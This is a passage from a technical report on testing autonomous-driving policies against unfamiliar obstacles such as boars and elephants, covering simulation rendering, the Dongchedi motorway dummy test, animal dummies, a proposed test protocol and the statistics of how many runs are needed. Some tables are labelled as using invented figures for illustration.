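5. Give the vehicle a path and speed, and render what the test car's cameras would see.
6. Let the planner choose a path, move the car along it for half a second, and render the next images.

Because of the third step, the obstacle's position can be correct even if its appearance is wrong. The simulator uses the vehicle's box to detect collisions, but the planner receives only the rendered images.

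Zhao and colleagues used this arrangement to measure how much the rendering affects the result. They took nine real scenes, removed all the traffic except one vehicle, and had that vehicle cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the car. With two settings for distance and speed, this gave 54 runs per rendering method. Every run used the same planner, GTRS-Dense.

| Background | How the other vehicle was drawn | Runs without a collision |
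|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | Reconstructed from the recording | 12 of 54 |
| Street Gaussians | Generated by Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 |
| Street Gaussians | Generated by TRELLIS | 33 of 54 |
| Street Gaussians | Generated by RECAST | 34 of 54 |
| OmniRe | Reconstructed from the recording | 19 of 54 |
| OmniRe | Generated by TRELLIS | 32 of 54 |
| OmniRe | Generated by Asset Harvester | 33 of 54 |

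Replacing the reconstructed vehicles with RECAST's raised the share of collision-free runs by 41 percentage points, from 22% to 63% (95% confidence interval for the increase: 26 to 56 points). The original recording captured each vehicle from only a few angles. When a vehicle turned or approached from a new direction, its reconstruction had holes and distorted surfaces, and the planner often failed to avoid the vehicle.

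A tester who used only the first method would have blamed the planner for many crashes that the rendering probably caused. The planner's true success rate may still differ from 63%, because nobody repeated these encounters with real cars, and a renderer could make a vehicle easier to notice than a real one. RECAST's images were more realistic than the original reconstructions on several automatic measures. The three generators gave similar results, so most of the improvement seems to come from having a complete vehicle rather than from RECAST's method.

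The effect could be larger for an unseen animal. Zhao and colleagues adapted their generator using images of about 12,000 real vehicles and left pedestrians and other road users to future work. A vehicle is also rigid, so the simulator can slide it along a path, whereas a deer needs moving legs, a changing posture and feet that stay on the ground. If a planner fails to react to a stiff deer gliding across the road, the tester cannot tell whether the cause was the unfamiliar class or the unrealistic movement.

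Reconstruction also works best close to the recorded path. When Lin and colleagues generated training data this way, they discarded runs that strayed too far from the recording because the images became unreliable. This limits tests in which the car should steer around the obstacle, since a wide swerve moves the cameras to places the original car never visited. A policy that uses lidar also needs simulated lidar points, but RECAST gives the planner only camera images.

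A test of planning alone can leave out images. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added unusual road users to recorded traffic and gave planners a description of the scene instead of pictures. They tested the planners on more than 230 scenarios without retraining them. The best planner on the collision-prone scenarios scored 0.651 out of 1 overall. One learned model, Diffusion Planner, made the most progress (0.935) but scored only 0.425 for safety. This kind of test avoids rendering faults and can reveal a planner that copes badly with unfamiliar movement, but it cannot show whether the car would have detected the obstacle.

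### Generated elephants

A generative model can produce an obstacle that no test car has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes one such model, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a large, varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained its version to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, arranging the road and traffic, or steering the simulated car. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a longhorn cow, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

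Waymo argues that its generator stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where reconstructions break down. That would help with tests where the car must swerve or turn round. But Waymo gives no measurements of how closely its generated animals match real ones and does not report how its driving system responded to them. The clips show that the generator can produce such scenes, but they are not evidence that the car handles elephants safely.

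A generated animal should look convincing, have the right size, produce realistic lidar reflections and keep its shape from one moment to the next. The lidar reflections are especially hard to check because Waymo uses the generator for situations its cars have never encountered, so there may be no real scan for comparison. The animal should also behave realistically. A generator may learn from videos how an elephant walks, but those videos may contain few examples of an elephant reacting to a braking car.

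To get some evidence of whether generated elephants are realistic, a tester could generate scenes with dogs and deer, which the cars have recorded, and compare the animals' height, speed, turning and lidar points with those in the recordings. If the generated deer move too smoothly or always cross in a straight line, the tester has little reason to trust the generated elephants. A good match would be encouraging, but the generator was probably trained on many more videos of dogs and deer than of elephants near roads, so its elephants may still be less realistic.

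Generated scenes can also be difficult to score. A hand-built simulator stores the pig's exact position and can detect a collision. A scene generated from a written prompt may come without object positions, so the tester would have to estimate them from the images or lidar, and an error of a metre could make a near miss count as a crash.

An obstacle is also no longer unseen if the model has trained on generated scenes that show it. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo is using generated worlds to train its driving technology on rare situations. If those situations include elephants, then elephants are not an unseen class, even if none of the cars has encountered a real one. The training-data audit should therefore search the prompts used to generate scenes as well as the images.

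The developer could still make a narrower claim, that a policy trained on generated elephants also responds safely to real ones. This would be useful, but testing it requires real sensor data. If the same generator produced both the training and the test scenes, the policy may pass only because it has learned what that generator's elephants look like.

### A model that learned its simulator's faults

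The developers of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, found that a model can do well in a simulator by reacting to faults in the images. They wanted to teach the model to steer back after drifting off the correct path, but human drivers rarely drift far, so the recordings contained few examples. They therefore shifted the recorded images to show what the camera would have seen from a different position, and trained the model to predict the human driver's path from there.

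Shifting an image distorted it, and the distortion grew with the distance from the path the human drove. An undistorted image therefore meant the car was on that path. The model learned to measure the distortion instead of working out where the road went. It drove well in the simulator, but real cameras produce no such distortion, so on a real road it always predicted that the car was on the correct path and never corrected a mistake.

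To solve this, the developers first trained the vision part of the model on undistorted recordings and limited how much information it could pass on. The limit encouraged it to keep what it needed to plan a path and discard the rest, including signs of distortion. They then froze the vision part and trained only the part that chooses the path in the simulator. The new model could steer back to its path in simulation and on the road.

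An inserted pig could provide a similar shortcut, because it may have sharper edges than the rest of the image, less camera noise or no proper shadow. A policy trained on many inserted obstacles could learn to brake for these signs of editing. It would then stop for any inserted animal, including classes absent from its training, but still hit a real pig.

Using different rendering methods for training and testing makes this less likely. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on 50 dangerous scenes from a video generator, then tested it in NeuroNCAP, which uses reconstructed drives. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and that of another planner, SparseDrive, fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. The planners could not have improved just by recognising faults peculiar to the video generator. However, both the training and test scenes featured dangerous vehicles, so the result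 does not show that the planners generalise to a new class of obstacle.

### Check the rendering before testing the obstacle

The tester should first render the original drive without adding an obstacle, and check that the model plans nearly the same path from the rendered images as from the recorded ones, as the planners did in Lin and colleagues' comparison. This check covers only the recorded route, so the tester should also look at images rendered from the positions the car reaches in closed-loop runs.

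Next, the tester should pass a familiar obstacle through the same process as the unfamiliar one. Suppose the claim concerns a man with a pushcart. The tester finds recordings in which a pedestrian steps into the lane, removes the pedestrian, and puts a digital copy back in the same place. The tester then replaces the copy with the man and his cart. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

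| What the model sees | Share of clips in which it plans to stop |
|---|---|
| The recorded pedestrian in the lane | 95% |
| A digital copy of the pedestrian in the lane | 91% |
| A digital man with a pushcart in the lane | 74% |
| The same man and cart on the pavement | 4% |
| A re-rendered patch of empty road in the lane | 2% |

The fairer comparison is between the two digital obstacles, which differ by 17 percentage points. The recorded pedestrian and the digital cart differ by 21 points, but 4 of these come from the rendering. The last two rows are negative controls. If the model often planned to stop for the empty patch, it would be reacting to signs of editing, and its successes with the cart would be little evidence that it responds to the cart itself.

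If the model had planned to stop for only 40% of the digital pedestrians, the tester would need to fix the rendering before drawing any conclusion about carts.

Even when the familiar obstacle passes, a generator trained on many pictures of people and few of pushcarts may draw the cart less well, and that difference would be part of the 17-point gap. To check this, the tester can repeat the runs with a cart from a second generator, or build the digital cart from photographs of a real one taken from every side. For a policy that uses lidar, the tester can also scan the real cart with the car's own sensor at several distances and compare the number and position of the lidar points with those in the simulation. If the gap stays close to 17 points with each version of the cart, faulty rendering is a much less likely explanation.

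## Test with dummies on a closed road

A dummy on a real road avoids rendering faults, because the car's cameras, radar and lidar pick up a physical object. The test also includes the car's real brakes, tyres and processing delays. But each run takes minutes to set up, a collision can damage the car, and a foam boar only approximates a real one.

Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform owned by ByteDance, ran the best-known test of this kind. In July 2025 it published a video in which 36 cars drove through staged hazards on a closed motorway. One hazard was a dummy boar that ran across the road, and only one car avoided it.

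### The Dongchedi motorway test

Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, tested cars on a closed 15-kilometre stretch of two-lane motorway. The cars came from more than 20 brands and drove at about 120 km/h, according to Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests*. All were ordinary production cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a driver to supervise them.

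Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* describes the six scenarios. Most of the results come from Thompson's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars* (2025).

| Scenario | Cars that passed |
|---|---|
| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car | 14% |
| Roadworks close the lane | Seven cars |
| Roadworks at night, with a truck partly in the open lane | 47% |
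| An unlit car stands across two lanes at night | 27% |
| A car joins from a slip road and cuts across the lanes | A small number |
| A boar runs across the road | One car, a Tesla Model X |

A Tesla Model 3 recognised the boar dummy but did not slow down enough to avoid it. A few other cars braked enough that the collision was minor. A Mercedes C-Class hit the dummy and lost its radar sensor.

Testing on a real motorway was a strength. Some carmakers allow certain functions only on public roads, or only on motorways, so the same cars might not have driven themselves on a test track.

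Each car had one attempt at each scenario (Luo, 2025, *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*). A car that avoids the boar half the time has an even chance of passing such a test. A second attempt can give a different result. In Dongchedi's follow-up test on city streets, for example, a Model 3 drove into a cycle and pedestrian lane at a roundabout on its first try and took the correct route on its second (Electrek, *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*).

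### The figure of 216

The 216 in Electrek's headline, "36 cars, 216 crashes", is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. That would be the number of runs if every car had completed every scenario, not the number of crashes. Electrek's own article calls the figure "poetic license".

The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Visor's list of results for individual cars supports this total. It covers 32 of the 36 cars, with 40 passes in 165 runs, which leaves a plausible four passes in 18 runs for the other four cars.

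The reports do not give the number of cars that faced the boar, and some of the 33 missing runs may have been boar runs. Some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. Visor lists 13 cars with six runs each, so those must have faced the boar, and so did the damaged Mercedes. The total is therefore between 14 and 36 cars, of which about 3% to 7% avoided the boar.

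### The dispute over the method

Critics said that Dongchedi had not used the same speed and following distance for every car. Others suspected that the human drivers had intervened or that something had blocked the sensors in some runs. Some called the scenarios too extreme. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* reports that Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, defended the test by saying that nobody can control every variable on a real road.

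Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standard conditions and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested, not to a system's overall ability. It also complained that people were misusing its videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. CCTV had at first presented the test as a joint project but edited its post the same day to remove its name.

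The carmakers mostly avoided arguing about individual runs. The Huawei-backed alliance HIMA, whose cars include the Aito and Luxeed models, said it had seen the test and would not comment. Tesla's vice-president Grace Tao said the company did not care about rankings. A manager at GAC Toyota said its car had passed seven of the nine city scenarios. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the results showed that cars across the industry were weak at recognising non-standard obstacles.

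The complaint about speed and distance is most serious for the boar scenario. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car at 120 km/h needs about 109 metres to stop. A chart in *Wildunfall ab 80 wird’s gefährlich* (2017), from the German hunting association Deutscher Jagdverband, shows what happens if an animal jumps out 60 metres ahead of a human driver. A driver doing 80 km/h can stop in time, but one doing 100 km/h hits the animal at 61 km/h. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7.5 m/s², which appear to be the chart's assumptions, a driver doing 120 km/h would hit it at about 96 km/h.

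The English-language reports do not give the distance at which Dongchedi released the boar. The Model X avoided it on one run, but the other cars may not have had the same chance if the distance varied. Thompson also cites the YouTuber Wheelsboy, who noted that the cars were travelling faster than 120 km/h, the highest speed at which Chinese carmakers say their emergency braking works.

### Musk's comment about training data

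Elon Musk shared the results on X and commented that "Tesla achieved the top results in China despite having no local training data". He blamed the lack of data on laws against data export (TechNode, 2025). If he were right, the results would be evidence that Tesla's model generalises, though only to a new country.

The first half is correct for the motorway. Both Teslas passed five of six scenarios, and no other car passed more than three. In the city test, the Model X came first again, passing eight of nine scenarios, but the Model 3 passed five and finished behind several Chinese cars.

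The second half is Tesla's own account of its training data, and no outsider has audited it. Tesla plausibly could not use recordings from its Chinese customers, since it had been seeking permission to move data stored in Shanghai to the United States, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). But an export ban does not prevent a company from training on web videos or simulations of Chinese roads.

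Even if Tesla had no footage from China, its training data could still include boars, since wild boar and pigs also live in countries where Tesla does collect data. The two Teslas also had different results with the boar, so the comment explains at most one of the results. Electrek suggests that the cars may have been running different software versions.

### Why the test cannot settle generalisation

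Nobody outside the companies knows which of the 36 cars had been trained on boars. Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety expert interviewed by Dongchedi, attributed failures in rare situations to missing examples: "You won't find them in any training dataset." That may be true of some cars, but he offered no audit of anyone's data, and it is a poor assumption about the whole industry. GearJunkie reports that Volvo introduced a function called Large Animal Detection in 2016.

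The test also didn't include a familiar obstacle crossing at the same point and speed, so the cars may have hit the boar because of the speed or the short warning rather than because it was unfamiliar.

The city test, where 58% of cars stopped for children who ran into the road, is a poor substitute for the missing comparison. It used lower speeds, fewer cars and a different road, and two scooters stopped to let the children cross, which could have warned the cars. The stopped vehicles in the other motorway scenarios are no better because they did not move across the lane.

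In 2020 the German automobile club ADAC sent a boar dummy across the path of a VW T-Cross and a Mitsubishi Eclipse Cross. Neither car avoided the collision, but in some situations they gave a warning and helped to brake, according to Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten mit 180-Kilo-Keiler*. Makers at the time tuned emergency braking only for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the cars seem to have responded partially to a kind of obstacle their systems weren't designed for. However, the test involved only two cars, and the article gives no comparable result for a pedestrian.

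A later ADAC test of emergency braking in reverse shows why the familiar dummy matters. Auto-Medienportal reports that a BYD Seal braked in time for crossing pedestrians and cyclists but ran into static obstacles. A tester who had tried only a stationary pushcart behind that car might have thought it failed because the obstacle was a pushcart, rather than because it was stationary.

### Animal dummies

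Carmakers use two very different kinds of animal dummy, one of which is for measuring damage. Volvo's moose weighs 793 pounds (360 kilograms) and has no head because it is built to reproduce how the legs and torso strike the car, according to Popular Science's *Volvo XC60 crashes into a 793-pound moose dummy*. A camera-based model may not respond to it as it would to a real moose. The other kind, for testing driving policies, has to look like the animal to every sensor and do little harm when the car hits it.

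The Austrian company 4activeSystems sells dummies of this second kind. Its data sheet, 4activeSystems' *4activeAN* (2024), gives these sizes:

| Animal | Length | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe deer | 0.96 m | 1.09 m | 4.5 kg |
| White-tailed deer | 1.49 m | 1.21 m | 7.5 kg |
| Wild boar | 1.58 m | 1.02 m | 14 kg |
| Moose | 2.49 m | 1.93 m | 35 kg |

The company says the dummies give a realistic response to cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. Moving legs and heating are optional, and both can affect test results. A running animal's legs move alternately faster and slower than its body, which spreads the frequencies in the radar echo. A dummy with stiff legs doesn't produce this spread, and an unheated one may be nearly invisible to a thermal camera.

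A tester should measure the dummy rather than rely on the maker's description alone. International standards, such as ISO (2021), already specify the size, shape and reflection of car dummies, and an animal dummy needs a similar specification. Toyota and two American research institutes have collected some of the necessary data by taking many thousands of radar and lidar measurements of deer. The tester can drive past the dummy with the same sensors and check that its echoes fall within the range of those from real animals.

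The data sheet limits impacts to 50 km/h. A car that failed to brake in a test like Dongchedi's would hit the dummy at more than twice that speed.

### Official test programmes

In 2025 the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute tested more than 40 models in situations that included animals crossing a motorway, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). The report says the technology has improved significantly, but it gives no pass rate for animals.

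*IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*, from the Southeast Asian car-safety programme ASEAN NCAP, includes a public-road test for driver assistance. The test covers tasks such as motorway exits, roundabouts and junctions, but has no animal scenario. No official programme appears to have published separate results for an animal dummy.

### A better protocol

The protocol below keeps Dongchedi's closed motorway and its boar, and adds the comparisons that the test lacked. Its numbers are illustrative.

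**Release both dummies at the same point.** The tester first decides where the car and the dummy would meet if the car did not react. If the car travels at speed *v*, and the dummy starts at distance *s* from the middle of the car's path and moves at speed *u*, the tester should release the dummy when the car is at distance

*D* = *v* × *s* / *u*

from the meeting point. For a car at 80 km/h and a dummy that starts 12 metres away and runs at 4 metres per second, *D* is about 67 metres. The car needs about 52 metres to stop, so the run is passable. A running adult can also reach 4 metres per second, so a pedestrian dummy can make exactly the same movement. Purdue University's *ADAS Surrogate Development & Testing* describes a pedestrian mannequin with human-like radar and lidar reflections that would suit this role. As with the simulated pushcart, the tester should measure *s* from the front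 edge of each dummy.

**The test should include a version in which the dummy boar halts in the lane.** If the dummy keeps running, a car may miss it without being able to stop. At 120 km/h, the same release leaves the car 100 metres, which is 9 metres too short for a full stop. A car that brakes promptly still reaches the dummy's path more than a second later than it would without braking, and by then the dummy has cleared the lane. If the dummy halts in the lane, the same car hits it at about 38 km/h. Because a car can avoid the running dummy and still hit the halted one, the tester should report the two versions separately.

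**Run controls for the equipment and for needless braking.** A motorised platform or a cable usually pulls the dummy, and the car may react to that instead. Each set of runs could contain these conditions:

| What the car meets | Correct response | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult dummy crosses | Avoid it | Familiar obstacle |
| Child dummy crosses | Avoid it | Familiar obstacle closer to the boar's height |
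| Boar dummy crosses | Avoid it | The obstacle in the claim |
| Empty platform crosses | Drive on, if the platform is low enough to be harmless | Reveals a reaction to the equipment |
| Boar dummy stands well off the road | Drive at normal speed | Reveals needless braking |

**The tester should randomise the order of runs within each set.** Otherwise the boar may always come last, when the light is fading and the brakes are hot. Dongchedi's test also had fewer cars left for the later hazards, so the cars that met them were not a random sample. After any collision, the tester should check the sensors' alignment before the next run.

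Testers should repeat the whole set in daylight and in the dark, including the adult dummy both times. When ADAC tested emergency braking in dense fog, many cars failed to detect crossing pedestrians reliably, according to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*. A test with only a boar dummy in those conditions would have mostly measured the effect of fog, rather than whether the cars generalise to boars.

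**Every run should count.** ASEAN NCAP's rule for repeated encounters drops the worst 10% of results, and at least one, before averaging the rest. A car that avoided a boar dummy in nine runs and hit it in the tenth would score 100%. Dropping the worst results may be reasonable for motorway exits in unpredictable traffic, but here it would hide the failures the test is meant to find.

**The tester should record the software version and block updates until all the runs are complete.** *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) covers 148 emergency-braking runs with five cars over four calendar years, by day and night, at speeds from 35 to 80 mph. The targets were stationary vehicles, but the same approach would show whether an update had changed a car's response to a boar.

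**The log should show which layer braked.** It should contain the policy's planned speed, any emergency-braking command and the driver's pedal and steering inputs, all timestamped by the same clock. In Dongchedi's first scenario, a Xiaomi SU7 signalled emergency braking, stopped slowing for a moment, then braked again and crashed. Video alone cannot show whether two systems were giving conflicting commands. Testers without access to the logs can at least film the pedals, which would have helped check the suspicion that Dongchedi's drivers had intervened.

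The tester can raise the speed in steps, starting at 50 km/h, the limit for the dummy, and going faster only if the car has reliably slowed before reaching the dummy. A car that fails at 50 km/h does not continue, and the report should list its remaining runs as "not attempted because of failure at a lower speed". Leaving them out would make the results at 80 km/h look better than they are, because they would include only cars that had done well at lower speeds.

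## Work out how many runs are needed

A car that stops for a boar dummy in all ten test runs might still hit it one time in four. Test reports rarely state this uncertainty. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested vision-language-action models on robots. The papers typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. Much of the recent work on this uncertainty concerns robot arms, but the arithmetic is the same for cars.

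### When no run fails

Suppose a policy fails a certain test with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. It passes one run with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs without a failure, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. If the true rate were higher, all ten runs would succeed less than one time in 20.

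| Runs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*, the rule used earlier for clips in a data audit.

Some authors use a two-sided interval, which divides the 5% between the two ends. For 20 passes in 20 runs, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could be up to 16.8%, compared with 14% for a one-sided interval. A report should state which convention it uses.

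### When some runs fail

An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning to runs with failures. Suppose a car hits the boar in 2 of 20 runs. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 31.7%, the failure rate at which the chance of two or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is 1.2%, the rate at which the chance of two or more failures is 2.5%. The car's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

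A simple "plus or minus" figure works badly near 0% or 100%. *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for ten runs at a success rate near 90%, which would extend the interval to 109%. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%. For nine passes in ten, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. The exact interval is slightly wider, at 55.5% to 99.7%.

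A tester who allows no failures will reject many good policies. Each row below describes a test that, if passed, supports a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a policy with a true success rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees a failure and then extends the test to 93 has given the policy a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't account for.

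### What counts as one observation

These formulas count independent observations, and what counts as one observation depends on the claim. If a model completes a hundred clean runs with one deer dummy at one bend, the upper bound on its failure rate for that dummy at that bend is just under 3%. For a claim about animals in general, those runs count as a single observation because the tester has tried only one animal, so the upper bound is 95%.

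Failures often cluster by object. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed 14 roadside objects in CARLA one at a time, each sticking out half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. The driving model TFv6 passed 12 of the objects in all three runs, but stayed behind the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each. Counted by run, it failed to pass 4 times in 42, which gives an exact interval of 3% to 23%. Counted by object, it had failures with 2 of 14, which gives an interval of 2% to 43%. The wider interval is the one that applies to objects outside the test.

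If a policy passed with all 17 of Fail2Drive's animal models, the 95% upper bound on the share of new animals it would fail with would be 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or about 16%. This holds only if the 17 were drawn at random from the animals in the claim, but the developers chose them, and an animal's shape affected how some driving models responded. To make a random draw, a tester could list the species in a country's collision records and pick from the list at random. Fail2Drive's animal class also appears to have only ten pairs of routes. With one animal per pair, a test could cover at most ten species, and passing with all ten would give an upper bound of about 26%.

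*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, applies the same rule to unfamiliar objects. It recommends 20 objects with five trials each for a first screening, and about 93 objects to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points. Half of the 40 papers that stated how many unseen objects they used had ten or fewer.

### Repeated seeds

Running the same place with several random seeds adds less information than visiting new places. If *m* runs share a place, and their outcomes have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if unrelated, 1 if always the same), then *n* runs are worth about

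*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. The pushcart test sketched earlier had 60 runs per version, with three seeds at each of 20 places. If *ρ* is 0.5, these are worth 30 independent runs. If it is 1, they are worth 20, and the bound after a clean record rises from 5% to 14%.

Corrections of this kind can be unreliable when there are few groups. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) gives this warning about repeated jobs within a robot's run. It is simpler to record one result per place, such as "passed all three runs", and count places rather than runs.

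CARLA can give different results even with the same seed. Bulat and colleagues ran the same situation with the same seed five times and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. The repeats therefore showed how much the score could vary after the crash, but gave no new information about whether the car would crash. The robot simulator Isaac Sim repeated exactly on the researchers' setup, so a hundred runs there of a policy with no randomness of its own would all give the same result.

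A claim about a training method needs several trained copies of the model. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a CARLA study of driving in unfamiliar towns, ran each copy for 60 episodes per town but counted the copy as one observation. With only three copies, the interval is wide. Zhong and colleagues' three copies succeeded on 63.0% of Fail2Drive's new routes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is

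63.0 ± 4.3 × 2.6 / √3 = 63.0 ± 6.5

where 4.3 is the standard multiplier for three observations. Hundreds of extra simulator runs on the same three copies would not remove the uncertainty that comes from training.

### Compare matched pairs

In a paired test, only pairs with different outcomes help show which obstacle is harder. If a car stops for both the pedestrian and the boar at the same place, or hits both, that pair provides no evidence about which is harder.

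Suppose a tester runs both obstacles at 40 places. The car succeeds only with the pedestrian at 10 places and only with the boar at 2. These counts are invented. If the obstacle made no difference, each of the 12 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 1 has no heads, 12 have one and 66 have two. The chance of two or fewer is therefore

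(1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 1.9%

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a *p*-value of 0.039. This is an exact sign test, also called McNemar's exact test. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses it to compare two versions of a robot policy from the same starting conditions.

The result depends on more than the success rates. In every row of this invented example, the car succeeds with 90% of pedestrians and 70% of boars.

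| Both succeed | Only pedestrian succeeds | Only boar succeeds | Both fail | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 26 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 24 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.077 |

A tester who publishes only "90% and 70%" has thrown away the information needed for the test.

Even a very large test can produce too few collisions for a firm conclusion. *MOVER* (2026) compares versions of a planner on nuScenes recordings. In 15,357 checks per version, the planned paths of one version ended in a collision 29 times and those of another 18 times. The second version had 38% fewer collisions, but the exact *p*-value is 0.14. According to the paper, the evidence is even weaker than this because many checks came from the same scenes.

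A large *p*-value does not show that two obstacles are equally easy. For a claim such as "at most 5 points worse", the tester needs an interval for the gap. If *b* pairs favour the pedestrian, *c* favour the boar and there are *n* pairs in all, an approximate 95% interval is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 10, 2 and 40, the gap is 20 ± 16 percentage points, or roughly 4 to 36. To support the claim, the upper end of that range would have to be 5 points or less.

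To plan a test that should detect a gap *δ*, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* uses

*n* = [1.96√*π* + 0.84√(*π* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

where *π* is the share of pairs expected to differ. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. A gap of 20 points needs 57 pairs if 30% of them differ, and 96 if half do. Small gaps are much more expensive. *MESA* (2026) gave robot policies between 500 and 1,900 runs on each set of unfamiliar tasks, yet could not separate 11 of the 44 pairs of neighbours in its rankings.

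### One attempt per car and five routes per class

In the Dongchedi test, the Model X avoided the boar in its only attempt, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 95%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 5% for a car that hit the boar. One run per car is not enough to rank the Model X above the Model 3, because a single pair of differing results gives a *p*-value of 1.

The test gives more information about the cars as a group. One success among 36 cars gives an exact confidence interval of 0.1% to 15% for the share of such cars that would pass. If only 14 cars faced the boar, the upper limit rises to 34%. Either way, most comparable cars would probably have failed the same run.

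Fail2Drive's overall gap is well supported. SimLingo falls by about 24 percentage points across 100 pairs, and the *p*-value is below 0.001 whether the split is 24 pairs to none or 34 to 10, the two cases considered earlier. Gerstenecker and colleagues report no intervals or significance tests.

The results for single classes are much less certain, because most classes seem to have only five pairs. Even if a model passes all five familiar routes and fails all five new ones, the *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching that threshold would take at least six pairs. All four of the best models passed every familiar route and failed every new one when a wall blocked the road. The wall's effect is clear without a significance test, but five failures in five show only that the failure rate with such walls is above about 55%. For subtler changes, such as a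 car with no brake lights, five pairs can reveal a possible problem but are too few to measure it.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A car that stops for a boar half the time has a 3% chance of stopping in all of five planned runs. If the tester instead continues until the car has stopped five times in a row, and then publishes only those five runs, the chance of getting them within 50 runs is 55%. The same problem arises when a tester checks the *p*-value after every run and ends the test as soon as it falls below 0.05.

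Sequential tests let the tester stop early without exceeding the permitted rate of false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. The tester fixes the maximum number of trials and the permitted false-alarm rate in advance, and a precomputed rule determines after each trial whether to stop or continue. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary fixed-size test applied after every trial exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate, while the sequential tests did not.

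They also used the method to measure a generalisation gap. A robot cleaned up a spill in 80% of runs with a familiar towel and mug, but in 28% with unfamiliar ones. The sequential tests detected this difference after 7 to 14 trials of each kind. In other comparisons, where the differences were 8 and 9 percentage points, the tests were still inconclusive after 100 trials of each kind. The unfamiliar set contained one new towel and one new mug, so the result is firm for those two objects but is weak evidence about others.

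*Beyond Binary Success* uses a running score that starts at 1. After each pair, the tester multiplies it by

1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the results of the two runs, from 0 to 1, and *ξ* is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair. If the first condition is no better than the second, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop when it does. Suppose *r*₁ is the pedestrian run, *r*₀ is the boar run and *ξ* stays at 0.5. A pair in which only the pedestrian run succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. Eight such successes in a row bring the score to 25.6 and end the test. A one-sided sign test with a fixed number of pairs could reach the 5% level with five, so the freedom to stop at any time has a price when the number of pairs is small.

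The published method adjusts *ξ* as results arrive and needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests of a fixed size. It also works with graded results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when scored as pass or fail but only 18 with a continuous score. A driving tester could grade each run by impact speed, but that would test whether impacts are slower on average, not whether the car avoids them. If testing stops early, the tester should replace the ordinary exact interval with a confidence sequence, which is wider but remains valid however often someone looks at the results.

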